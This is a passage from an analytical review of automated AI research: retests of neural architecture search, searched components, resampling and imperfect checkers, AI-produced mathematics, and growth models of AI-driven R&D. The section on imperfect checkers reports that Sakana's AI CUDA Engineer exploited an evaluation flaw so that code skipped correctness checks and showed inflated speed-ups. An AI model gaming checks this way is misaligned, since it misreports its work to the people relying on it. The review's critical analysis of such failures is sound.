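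Learning from earlier results helped modestly in these compute-heavy searches. In the NASNet experiments, the best network from reinforcement learning was a little over one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. Zoph and colleagues noted that this gap was smaller than in the 2016 work, and suggested that a well-built search space makes random search hard to beat.

### Random search gets a fair budget

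Few groups had enough computing power to train 20,000 networks. In 2018, a method called ENAS cut the computation required from thousands of GPU-days to about one through weight sharing, in which all candidate designs use a common set of trained parameters. The system can then score a new design without training it from scratch. DARTS, another popular method, also shared weights. The papers introducing these methods compared them with random search, but the ENAS paper used a single random design, and the DARTS paper used 8 on one task and 24 on the other.

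Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two versions of random search with a budget similar to that of DARTS. The first samples designs at random and stops training the weak ones early. Every design trains for one pass through the data, the best quarter train for four times as long, and so on. The second combines random sampling with weight sharing.

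| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over ten training runs, except for ENAS, whose figure is a single best result. DARTS kept a small lead on images but lost its lead on text. A human-designed LSTM with a different output layer had already reached a perplexity of 54.4 on the Penn Treebank, better than any of the four.

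When Li and Talwalkar repeated their best text search with new random seeds, the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5. That one-point change is larger than any gap in the text column. They also examined 12 papers on new NAS methods from leading conferences. Six had released their search code, but none had published the random seeds, so nobody could reproduce the searches exactly.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even weaker baseline, a single design drawn at random with no search. They ran each method ten times and averaged the results. On the Penn Treebank, random designs had a perplexity of 60.1, slightly worse than ENAS (59.9) but better than DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0). On CIFAR-10, random designs were 96.44% accurate. DARTS was 0.18 points better, which could easily be chance, while ENAS and NAO had clearer leads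 of 0.35 and 0.42 points.

Weight sharing was a large part of the problem. Yu and colleagues built search spaces small enough that they knew every design's true performance, then compared the true ranking with the one that weight sharing gave. Weight sharing put about 60% of pairs in the right order for image networks and 50%, no better than chance, for recurrent cells. Its scores had lost most of the information that a search could have learned from. When the team trained the candidates separately, search clearly beat random sampling on image networks, as it had for Real and colleagues.

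### Separating the search from the training tricks

A published accuracy depends on the search, on the search space and on the way the authors train the final network. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated these contributions for eight methods on five image datasets. For each method, they drew eight random designs from its own search space and trained them with its own recipe. They then ran the search eight times and computed its relative improvement:

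$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_m - \text{Acc}_r}{\text{Acc}_r}$$

Here $\text{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched designs and $\text{Acc}_r$ that of the random ones. Of the 40 results, 13 were negative, meaning the searched designs were less accurate than the random ones. The average over all 40 was about 0.14%. Only one method, PDARTS, improved on random designs for all five datasets, by between 0.2% and 1.2%. Most of the methods had been tuned on CIFAR-10, and results on the other four datasets varied much more.

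The team then kept the designs random and changed only the training. Their full recipe, which added cutout, longer training, wider layers and several other tricks, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 3 points over the simplest recipe. The largest gain from any search on that dataset was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result.

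The DARTS search space also left little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from it, and all reached between 96.18% and 97.56% accuracy. A perfect search would have improved on the average design by about half a percentage point. Changing only the random seed moved a design's accuracy by 0.13 points on average, and only about 74% of pairs of designs kept the same order under two different seeds.

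This noise could also explain most of the disagreement the team found between rankings at different network depths. Many methods searched with 8 cells and built the final network with 20. The rankings at the two depths agreed on about 77% of pairs, which the team took as evidence that results transfer poorly between depths. But rankings from two seeds at the same depth agreed no better.

In a review of their own field, White and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They still hold that NAS has outdone the best human designs on many tasks, but they cite four studies in which simple baselines competed with leading methods. They recommend comparing every new method with random search, repeating each experiment and testing which parts of a method matter. They also count more than 1,000 NAS papers in about two years. A plot of published NAS methods over time would have risen steeply during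 years when, in retests, several of the leading methods did little better than architectures picked at random.

### Smaller pieces: activations, augmentation and optimisers

Other searches looked for a single component. These are easier to judge, because anyone can put the component into a different model and see whether it helps.

The most widely used result is probably Swish, an activation function, which is the simple formula that a network applies to the output of each unit. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found it in 2017 by searching combinations of basic functions:

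$$f(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. They reported that replacing the standard function, ReLU, with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points in one network and 0.6 in another. With $\beta$ set to 1, Swish is the same function that Hendrycks and Gimpel had already described in 2016 under the name SiLU. It has lasted very well. The Llama and Qwen language models use SwiGLU, which combines Swish with a gate, and the base model that Xu and colleagues gave to ASI-Arch uses SiLU inside its attention layers. But people designed SwiGLU, and the search arguably drew attention to a good function that already existed.

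AutoAugment (2018) searched for ways to distort training images, such as rotating them or changing their colours, so that a network learns to ignore such changes. A controller like NASNet's chose which distortions to combine and how often and how strongly to apply them. The search for ImageNet took about 15,000 GPU-hours. A year later, several of the same researchers published RandAugment, which picks a few distortions at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at the same strength, so only the number of distortions and their strength need tuning.

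On ResNet-50, a standard image network, AutoAugment and RandAugment each raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%. On a much larger network, RandAugment reached 85.0% and AutoAugment 84.4%. Larger networks needed stronger distortions, so settings found on a small proxy suited them less well. RandAugment is now common in training recipes for image models. It kept mainly AutoAugment's list of distortions, which people had written.

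A Google team led by David So ran two searches for improvements to the Transformer. The Evolved Transformer (2019) came from an evolutionary search on translation that gave more promising candidates more training. The team reported it matched a large Transformer's translation quality with 38% fewer parameters. It didn't displace the original Transformer, which scaled better in a 2022 comparison by Tay and colleagues.

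The Primer team reported in 2021 that their design cut the compute needed to train a 500-million-parameter language model by three quarters. According to White and colleagues, the search found two consistent improvements: squaring the output of ReLU, and adding small convolutions, which mix neighbouring words, after the attention heads. Few models use Primer as a whole, but squared ReLU appears in Karpathy's nanochat and in some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Many linear-attention designs, including DeltaNet, also contain short convolutions, though their designers may not have taken the idea from Primer.

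The optimiser Lion (2023) came from an evolutionary search over short programs, which people then simplified by hand. It keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and combines it with the current gradient $g$. Every parameter then moves by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of the result:

$$\text{update} = \text{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g\big)$$

Lion needs less memory than AdamW, and its developers reported that it used up to five times less compute to pretrain an image model. For language models, they claimed only similar or better performance than Adam-type optimisers. When Wen and colleagues compared Lion with a well-tuned AdamW, any speed-up was modest at best. Lion's developers said that Google had deployed it in a search-advertising model, but it hasn't become the standard for language models.

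VeLO (2022) used by far the most compute of these projects. Researchers at Google trained a neural network on thousands of small learning problems to act as an optimiser. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months, or around 2.9 million chip-hours on Google's own AI chips. They reported that VeLO needed no tuning and usually trained models faster than tuned versions of standard optimisers.

In 2023, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues independently tested VeLO on a benchmark suite from the industry group MLCommons. They found that it did have an important setting that needed tuning for each problem, that it wasn't faster than competing optimisers at reducing the training loss, and that it didn't reliably find better solutions. They questioned whether the investment had been worthwhile, and VeLO has seen little use since.

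### What lasted

In EfficientNet (2019), Tan and Le used a search to find a small network, then enlarged it with a rule devised by people, increasing its depth, width and input image resolution in fixed proportions. The largest version scored 84.3% on ImageNet. An enlarged version of AmoebaNet, an earlier searched design, had needed more than eight times as many parameters to reach the same accuracy, so the better scaling rule made that design look wasteful.

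In 2021, Bello and colleagues gave ResNet, a human design from 2015, modern training and a better scaling rule. The updated ResNets were about as accurate as EfficientNets and 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs. EfficientNet is still a common choice when a model has to be small, but the gap between searched and human designs had again depended heavily on factors other than architecture, here training and scaling.

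Search has worked best on designs for phones. A small version of NASNet scored 74.0% on ImageNet, beating the best human design with a similar amount of computation by 3.1 points, well over twice the large NASNet's lead. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) compared phone designs found by search with a demanding baseline of 15 to 30 random networks that all ran within a millisecond of the target time. Search gave substantial gains on some of the larger search spaces. Google's MobileNetV3 (2019) combined search with manual changes, and MobileNetV4 (2024) still relied on search.

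| Searched result | Original claim | Later test | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's recurrent cell | Perplexity 3.6 better than the record | Tuned LSTMs matched or beat it | Almost none |
| NASNet and AmoebaNet | Record ImageNet accuracy | EfficientNet matched AmoebaNet with an eighth of the parameters | Mostly as historical baselines |
| Swish | Up to 0.9 points on ImageNet | Held up, especially with a gate | Very common in language models |
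| AutoAugment | Better accuracy from learned distortions | Random choice from the same kind of list did as well | Largely replaced by RandAugment |
| Evolved Transformer | Same quality with 38% fewer parameters | The original Transformer scaled better | Rare |
| Primer | A quarter of the training cost | Parts of it proved useful separately | Squared ReLU in some language models |
| Lion | Up to five times less compute | At most a modest gain over tuned AdamW | Some |
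| VeLO | Faster than tuned optimisers, with no tuning | Not faster, and needed tuning | Little |
| EfficientNet | Same accuracy, an eighth of the size | Retrained ResNets were as accurate and faster | Common for small models |
| Phone designs | More accuracy at the same speed | Beat random search in larger search spaces | Common |

The activation functions probably lasted because each takes about one line of code, so thousands of people could test it in their own models and keep it only if it helped. Network designs for phones benefited because the search could measure how fast each network ran on a particular chip, which people find hard to predict from a diagram. In most of the other successes, people kept the simple part of a complicated result.

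The amount of compute a project used was a poor guide to whether its results would last. VeLO used far more than the other projects and has few users, while two researchers had proposed SiLU without any search. These are only ten cases, and companies may use searched components that they haven't disclosed. Still, a 2018 forecast that lasting improvements would be proportional to the GPU-hours used for NAS would have been badly wrong.

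### Does writing free-form code change this?

Xu and colleagues argue that ASI-Arch avoids the main weakness of NAS in this period, which was that it selected from candidates people had defined. They say a language model can instead invent a new design and write the code for it.

Searching over programs differs from searching a predefined space of designs. In the DARTS search space, even a random design works well, so a search has little to add. By contrast, most possible programs don't run at all, and even with a debugging agent, only 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts in the comparison with OpenEvolve gave a usable result. A wider space also leaves room for larger improvements, but many systems that use language models don't yet take advantage of this. *RevoNAD* (2025), which describes one such system, notes that recent language-model methods for NAS still searched within predefined spaces.

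In practice, a language model also searches a narrower space than code allows, because it tends to write variations on what it has read. The ASI-Arch team used a language model to classify where design components came from, and the results give some idea of how strong this tendency is. The last column below is a rough calculation from the published shares and assumes that successful and unsuccessful designs have similar numbers of components.

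| Source of the component | Share in all 1,773 designs | Share in the 105 successful designs | Chance that a component's design succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human literature | 51.7% | 48.6% | 5.6% |
| The system's earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% | 6.9% |
| Original ideas | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.9% |

About half of the ideas came from papers written by people, and a tenth were original. Designs with original components succeeded a little over half as often as designs with components from earlier experiments. Xu and colleagues consider this reliance on established knowledge desirable in such a specialised field, and they may be right if the goal is a high success rate. But the next design as important as the Transformer would presumably contain something original, and it would count as one success, the same as another arrangement of gates.

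The labels could also be wrong in either direction. The models behind ASI-Arch were trained on far more than the 100 papers in its knowledge base, so some "original" ideas may come from literature that the classifier didn't recognise. The system can also learn something from an experiment that no paper contains, and the table would not count that as original. Nobody has applied the same classification to papers by human researchers, who also build mostly on earlier work, so a tenth might be a normal share.

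Free-form search isn't entirely new. The searches behind Primer and Lion edited low-level programs instead of choosing from a set of predefined layers. They produced short, simple changes, some of which have lasted. But searching a wider space didn't make their headline claims robust. Lion's advantage over AdamW still depended on how well people had tuned AdamW.

That problem does not depend on the size of the search space, and free-form code may make it worse. Yang and colleagues could hold the training recipe fixed and vary only the architecture, but a model that writes its own code can change both at once. AdaMultiPathGateNet, one of ASI-Arch's five finalists, includes an entropy regulariser, a term that influences how its gates behave during training. An older NAS paper would have counted that term as part of the training recipe. If the regulariser helps, a similar one might also help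 a human-designed architecture with gates.

ASI-Arch's designs haven't yet been tested the way Melis and colleagues tested the 2016 cell. That would mean tuning the learning rate, regularisation and other settings separately for Gated DeltaNet and for the leading designs, then comparing them at their best. At 20 million parameters, each run took about 6 GPU-hours, so a hundred tuning runs for Gated DeltaNet would take around 600 GPU-hours, or 3% of the project's compute.

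## Discovery where every answer can be checked exactly

In some fields, a computer can check a result almost at once, whereas it took years of retesting to show which of the early searched designs were worth keeping. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, includes a small core program that checks every step of a proof. A new method for multiplying matrices is correct if its formulas expand to the right product. Rechecking such a result gives the same answer, with no seed noise, so the winner's curse doesn't apply and a laboratory can validly keep the only attempt in a thousand that passes.

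Exact checking removes doubt about whether a counted discovery is real, but it doesn't show what resources each success required, who chose the problems, or how valuable each result is.

### Many attempts at the same problems

Suppose a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that $k$ tries all fail is $(1-p_i)^k$, so the expected share of $M$ problems solved after $k$ tries each is

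$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

In an invented set of 300 problems, the model solves each of 100 easy ones half the time, each of 100 medium ones once in 100 tries, and each of 100 hard ones once in 10,000.

| Tries per problem | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 109.6 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.4 | 1.0 | 164.4 |
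| 1,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.5 | 209.5 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.2 | 263.2 |

Within each group, every extra try solves the same fraction of the remaining problems, so the number unsolved falls exponentially. The total solved across all groups, however, grows by roughly 45 to 60 problems for each tenfold increase in tries, because problems in a harder group start to be solved as an easier group runs out. The average number of tries per solution rises from 2 to 100 and then to 10,000.

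The same model would show proportional growth if the laboratory spent its compute on new problems instead. One try at each of 3,000 problems with this mix would give about 510 solutions, and one try at each of 6,000 would give about 1,020. So linear growth can come from adding problems, and it lasts only as long as someone can supply more of similar difficulty.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect of extra tries on a fixed set, using up to 10,000 per problem. On programming-contest problems, a small model called Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the share solved, $c$, roughly followed

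$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b})$$

where the fitted constants $a$ and $b$ are both negative. Brown and colleagues say that these fits are less exact than scaling laws for training, and one model's results on formal proofs departed from the formula noticeably.

If each problem follows an exponential curve, it is puzzling that the average follows a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential curves on individual problems in the same data and traced the power law to the spread of difficulty. After $k$ tries, the unsolved problems are mostly those with $p_i$ below about $1/k$. Suppose the density of problems near $p=0$ behaves like $Cp^{\,b-1}$, where $b$ is now a positive number. The unsolved share is then

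$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, C p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

for large $k$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which only sets a constant here. If $b$ is 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries halve the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of pile-up of very hard problems. One model in their data had no such pile-up, and its curve rose faster than any power law.

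The exponent therefore depends on the problem set as much as on the model. A benchmark with a different share of nearly impossible problems would give the same model a different scaling law. In simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues recovered the exponent by fitting the distribution of single-try success rates, which took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to get the same accuracy by fitting the curve itself.

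Even with stronger models, some problems still take far longer than others. *LEVER* (2026) ranks the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench by how much the company NearAI spent on each in a published run that solved them all. Outside the hardest 150, the median problem took 0.3 hours, while one of the hardest 50 took 5.5 days, over 400 times as long.

### When wrong answers pass

All of this assumes a perfect checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, deals with imperfect ones, such as the unit tests that programmers write to catch bugs. Suppose a wrong answer passes with probability $f$, and the system keeps trying until something passes. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

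$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula, so more compute can't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. If one wrong answer in 1,000 passes the checker, that share in the invented set is 99.9% for the easy problems, 91% for the medium ones and 9% for the hard ones. With enough tries, the checker would accept an answer to all 300 problems, but only about 200 of those answers would be right. Most of the wrong answers would be to the hard problems, where a discovery would have been most valuable.

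Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the tests on two coding benchmarks. No amount of resampling would let a weaker model match the single-try accuracy of a strong enough one.

Without an automatic checker, extra tries help even less. On school competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues increased the tries from 100 to 10,000, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they had to pick one answer without knowing the solution, either by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

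The formula treats $f$ as fixed, which is a generous assumption, because a search rewarded for passing a test will tend to return to whatever passes, including a loophole. In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times from its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrote machine-learning operations as code meant to run faster on NVIDIA chips. Outside programmers soon reran the code and found that one program with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was roughly three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. These programs would have counted as successes in a plot of verified speed-ups against compute, and a longer search would probably have added more of them.

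It is far harder to get a false proof past Lean, though people still have to set it up properly. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, a solution counts only if Lean's core accepts it without forbidden axioms, because anything can be proved from a false assumption. The paper also mentions an exploit of the checker that has since been fixed. A more ordinary risk is that the formal statement differs from the question mathematicians had in mind, so a valid proof answers the wrong question. Someone has to read the statement to check for this, which is much quicker than reading the proof.

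### From AlphaTensor to open conjectures

Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for matrix multiplication methods as a game. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, it found an exact method that uses 47 multiplications. The previous best, from Volker Strassen's work in 1969, used 49. AlphaTensor also reduced the record for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95, partly by starting from AlphaTensor's solution.

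FunSearch (2023) had a language model write programs that construct mathematical objects. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, in a geometry where each line has three points. The previous record was 496 points. Only 4 of 140 runs found the larger set, or about one in 35. The 136 failed runs don't weaken the result, but anyone funding such a search has to pay for them too.

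AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the approach to larger programs. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This improvement in AI research is small but usable, and engineers can check the code for correctness and time it on the real system.

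Proof search applies the same idea to whole theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues presented in May 2026, comes in a basic and a full version. The full version, described in *OEIS Open* (2026), keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps in them. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches and can send a single gap to AlphaProof, a specialised system that searches through possible proof steps. A partial proof has no objective score, so a cheaper model ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the higher-ranked ones are more likely to be revised next. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes validation, so noise in the rankings can waste compute but can't produce a false theorem.

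As with ShinkaEvolve and simple samplers, the question is whether all that machinery does better than plain repetition for the same money. *h1* (2026) compares a newer system with both versions of AlphaProof Nexus on six problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout. The published costs make a fair comparison difficult. The full version's figures leave out the cost of running AlphaProof, so the full version looks cheaper than it was. Like Tsoukalas and colleagues, *h1* also reports costs only for solved problems. All 16 of the h1 runs on one problem ended in timeout errors, so that problem has no reported cost, even though the runs used compute.

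*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts failed attempts on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance and each interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. It allowed $300 per problem and required a formal proof. About 3% of attempts succeeded, so the expected cost per solution was roughly $10,000. Only the newest model tested solved any problems. In further attempts, two conjectures were resolved in only one of three tries, and four of the solutions cost more than $300. By the end, 63 of the 68 problems remained open.

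More spending produces more proofs, but five successes are too few to show how the number of proofs grows with spending. The paper calls for measurements of how the number of solutions grows with the budget per attempt and with the number of attempts.

### What 722 manuscripts can and cannot show

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted a much larger set of results, with 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The company said it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and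 Grietzer, 2026).

The discoveries could therefore be counted as 722 manuscripts, 372 problems or about 234 full solutions. The success rate would be 9.3% if every problem with a result counts and 5.9% if only full solutions count. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. A different choice of problems could easily explain the gap, so a success rate means little without a list of the problems attempted.

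The manuscripts also depend on one another. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after release because a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the results, and an undetected sign error of this kind isn't a concern for those. Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but the remaining unformalised results could also fail in groups.

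OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. If the failed problems used as much compute as the successful ones, the whole project cost $0.4 million to $4 million. Including those failures, the cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with a result, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The failures may have cost more than the successes, since a model that finds a proof can stop early.

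The same gap appeared in August, when OpenAI announced ten proofs that it said had cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In October, OpenAI reported how many problems it had attempted, which partly answers Marcus's (2026) complaint in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate.

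To relate the number of discoveries to compute, a forecaster needs more than the number of problems and the average compute per success. They also need to know how much compute was used on failures, how the 4,000 problems were chosen and how many tries each one got. Above all, they need results on the same problems at several compute budgets, because a single average is consistent with a straight line, a power law or a curve that has already flattened. If OpenAI reported how many of the 4,000 the model solved within one, three, ten and thirty hours, others could fit a curve and test its prediction at a hundred hours.

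The average also combines very different efforts. One of the most important results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, didn't come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that it used far more than three hours.

The results vary even more in value than in cost, and a count of theorems measures neither their mathematical importance nor their practical use. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the solved problems among the 500 most important open ones, as ranked by AI models. They consider at least three of the solved problems worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, that lowers the power of the logarithm in the usual $n \log n$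 running time from 1 to 0.9999999999999, as Aaronson writes it. By that formula, the saving for a billion data points is less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson still expects the ideas in the papers to lead to practical uses once mathematicians understand them, so today's usefulness may be a poor measure of their value.

Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions already in the literature. The literature search was useful, but a perfect proof checker would have passed every correct proof, whether or not it was new.

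### A target with a known floor

Some searches have a limit that no amount of compute can move, and a proof that OpenAI released in November 2026 sets one for matrix multiplication. The exponent $\omega$ is the smallest power for which two $n \times n$ matrices can be multiplied in about $n^{\omega}$ operations. The schoolbook method gives 3. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, traces the progress since then:

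| Date | Best known upper bound on $\omega$ |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 |
| 2024 | 2.371 |
| Late September 2026 | 2.258 |
| October 2, 2026 | 2.25 |

The last two steps came from OpenAI's models. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon explained the faster method for other researchers. On November 24, OpenAI released its proof that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, with a Lean version that covers every algorithm using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Strassen had shown in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent for real or complex numbers, so no later method can lower the record there. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. A curve fitted to the records up to 2024, with a floor at 2, would not have predicted the sudden drop and would have set the limit too low.

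Between those two dates, the mathematicians Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam showed that the argument behind the October result could not give anything below 9/4. A different technique might still have done better. The November proof, however, applies to every method built from basic arithmetic operations. A search that has stopped improving looks the same whether it has reached the limit of its technique or the limit of the problem. The agent's own opinion is little help, as when the agent in Tan and colleagues' chip task declared a practical limit and later passed it. Very few problems in AI research have a proof of the best possible result.

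Even here, the floor applies to only one quantity. The theorem also gives a lower bound of $n^{9/4}/2$ on the number of multiplications or divisions needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices. For 4×4 matrices, this bound rounds up to only 12, while AlphaEvolve's method uses 48. Searches could keep finding better methods for particular sizes for years, each counting as a discovery, while the exponent stayed at 9/4.

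## From a discovery rate to a forecast of AI progress

A large gain on one component can be a small gain overall. For example, AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of code by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A forecaster who starts from discoveries per GPU-hour also has to allow for the fact that discoveries differ in size, some overlap in what they do, some fail on large models, and the experiments use compute that could have gone into training.

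### What a hundred discoveries add up to

Suppose a search finds 100 changes that each make training 1% more efficient on their own. The total gain depends on how they combine.

| How the 100 changes relate | Combined efficiency | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| All are alternatives for the same part of the model | $1.01$ | 1% |
| Ten parts, with ten alternatives for each | $1.01^{10}$ | 10% |
| All combine, but only half work at full scale | $1.01^{50}$ | 64% |
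| All combine, with some overlap | $1.01^{67}$ | 95% |
| All combine fully | $1.01^{100}$ | 170% |

The fourth row applies the overlap Gundlach and colleagues found among historical changes, which together produced about two-thirds of the predicted gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A plot of discoveries against compute would look the same in all five cases. ASI-Arch's 105 designs are closest to the first row, because they are alternatives for the same part of a model. The 20 improvements from Karpathy's agent could combine, because each built on the last, but their total saving of 11% averages only about 0.6% each.

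Experiments also use compute that could have gone to training. If a laboratory moves a fifth of its training compute into experiments, its next model gets 80% of the compute it would have had, and efficiency has to rise by 25% to make up for that. This would take 23 discoveries of 1% each, if their gains combine fully. A hundred 1% discoveries that were all alternatives for the same part would leave the laboratory with a worse model, because it could use only one of them. The efficiency gains carry over to later models, so a laboratory may accept a worse model at first.

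### The standard model of research output

Economists who study innovation usually relate research to progress with a formula that has two exponents. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling $A$ halves the compute needed for a given result, and let $E$ be the amount of research going on at a given time. Then the growth rate of efficiency is

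$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much faster progress becomes when more research happens at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice the research gives twice the pace. If it is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, the pace rises by only 41%. The exponent $\beta$ sets how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises. If $\beta$ is 1, the same research produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled. If $\beta$ is 0, progress gets no harder.

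A linear count of discoveries doesn't determine either exponent. Suppose a search finds ten improvements a month, indefinitely. If each one raises efficiency by 1% of its current level, efficiency grows by about 10% a month, so $\beta$ is 0. If each one instead adds 1% of the original level, by the time efficiency has doubled, a new discovery raises it by only 0.5%, so $\beta$ is 1. If the percentage gains shrank faster than that, $\beta$ would be higher.

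A search that spends compute at a steady rate never varies $E$, so it doesn't reveal the other exponent, $\lambda$. To measure $\lambda$, researchers would have to run the same search at different speeds. Ning and colleagues came close to doing so on Parameter Golf, where a team of ten agents ran trials eight times as fast as a single agent and did slightly better after the same number of trials. That suggests $\lambda$ is near 1 for that task, though the team was also organised differently.

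### Harder ideas, more researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research in many fields needs ever more effort to sustain the same rate of progress. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

We can use the model to estimate how much harder the ideas became. A steady pace requires $E^{\lambda}$ to grow in proportion to $A^{\beta}$. Over those four decades, $E$ grew 18-fold and the number of transistors on a chip grew about 3-million-fold. If $\lambda$ is 1, then $18 = (3{,}000{,}000)^{\beta}$, which makes $\beta$ about 0.2. Each doubling made the next one only about 14% harder.

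This matters for AI because the researchers could become software. If AI systems did all the research, doubling their efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many of them, so $E$ would grow in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of efficiency would then be proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and progress would speed up if $\lambda$ were larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if $r = \lambda/\beta$ were above 1. The two versions of the ten-a-month search show how much this depends on the size of discoveries. Full automation would make progress accelerate if $\beta$ were 0, but would only keep the pace constant if $\beta$ were 1.

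For chips, $r$ would be about 5, but Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. For AI software, Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three subfields, with central values of $r$ from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1.

Averaging over the subfields gives a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would multiply the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

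The $\lambda$ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should push the figure below 1. With a $\lambda$ of 1 and the same $\beta$, $r$ would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. Chan and colleagues suggest a possible cause. Compute grew quickly during the period behind the estimates, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added compute. They also say $r$ could be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training and because a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones.

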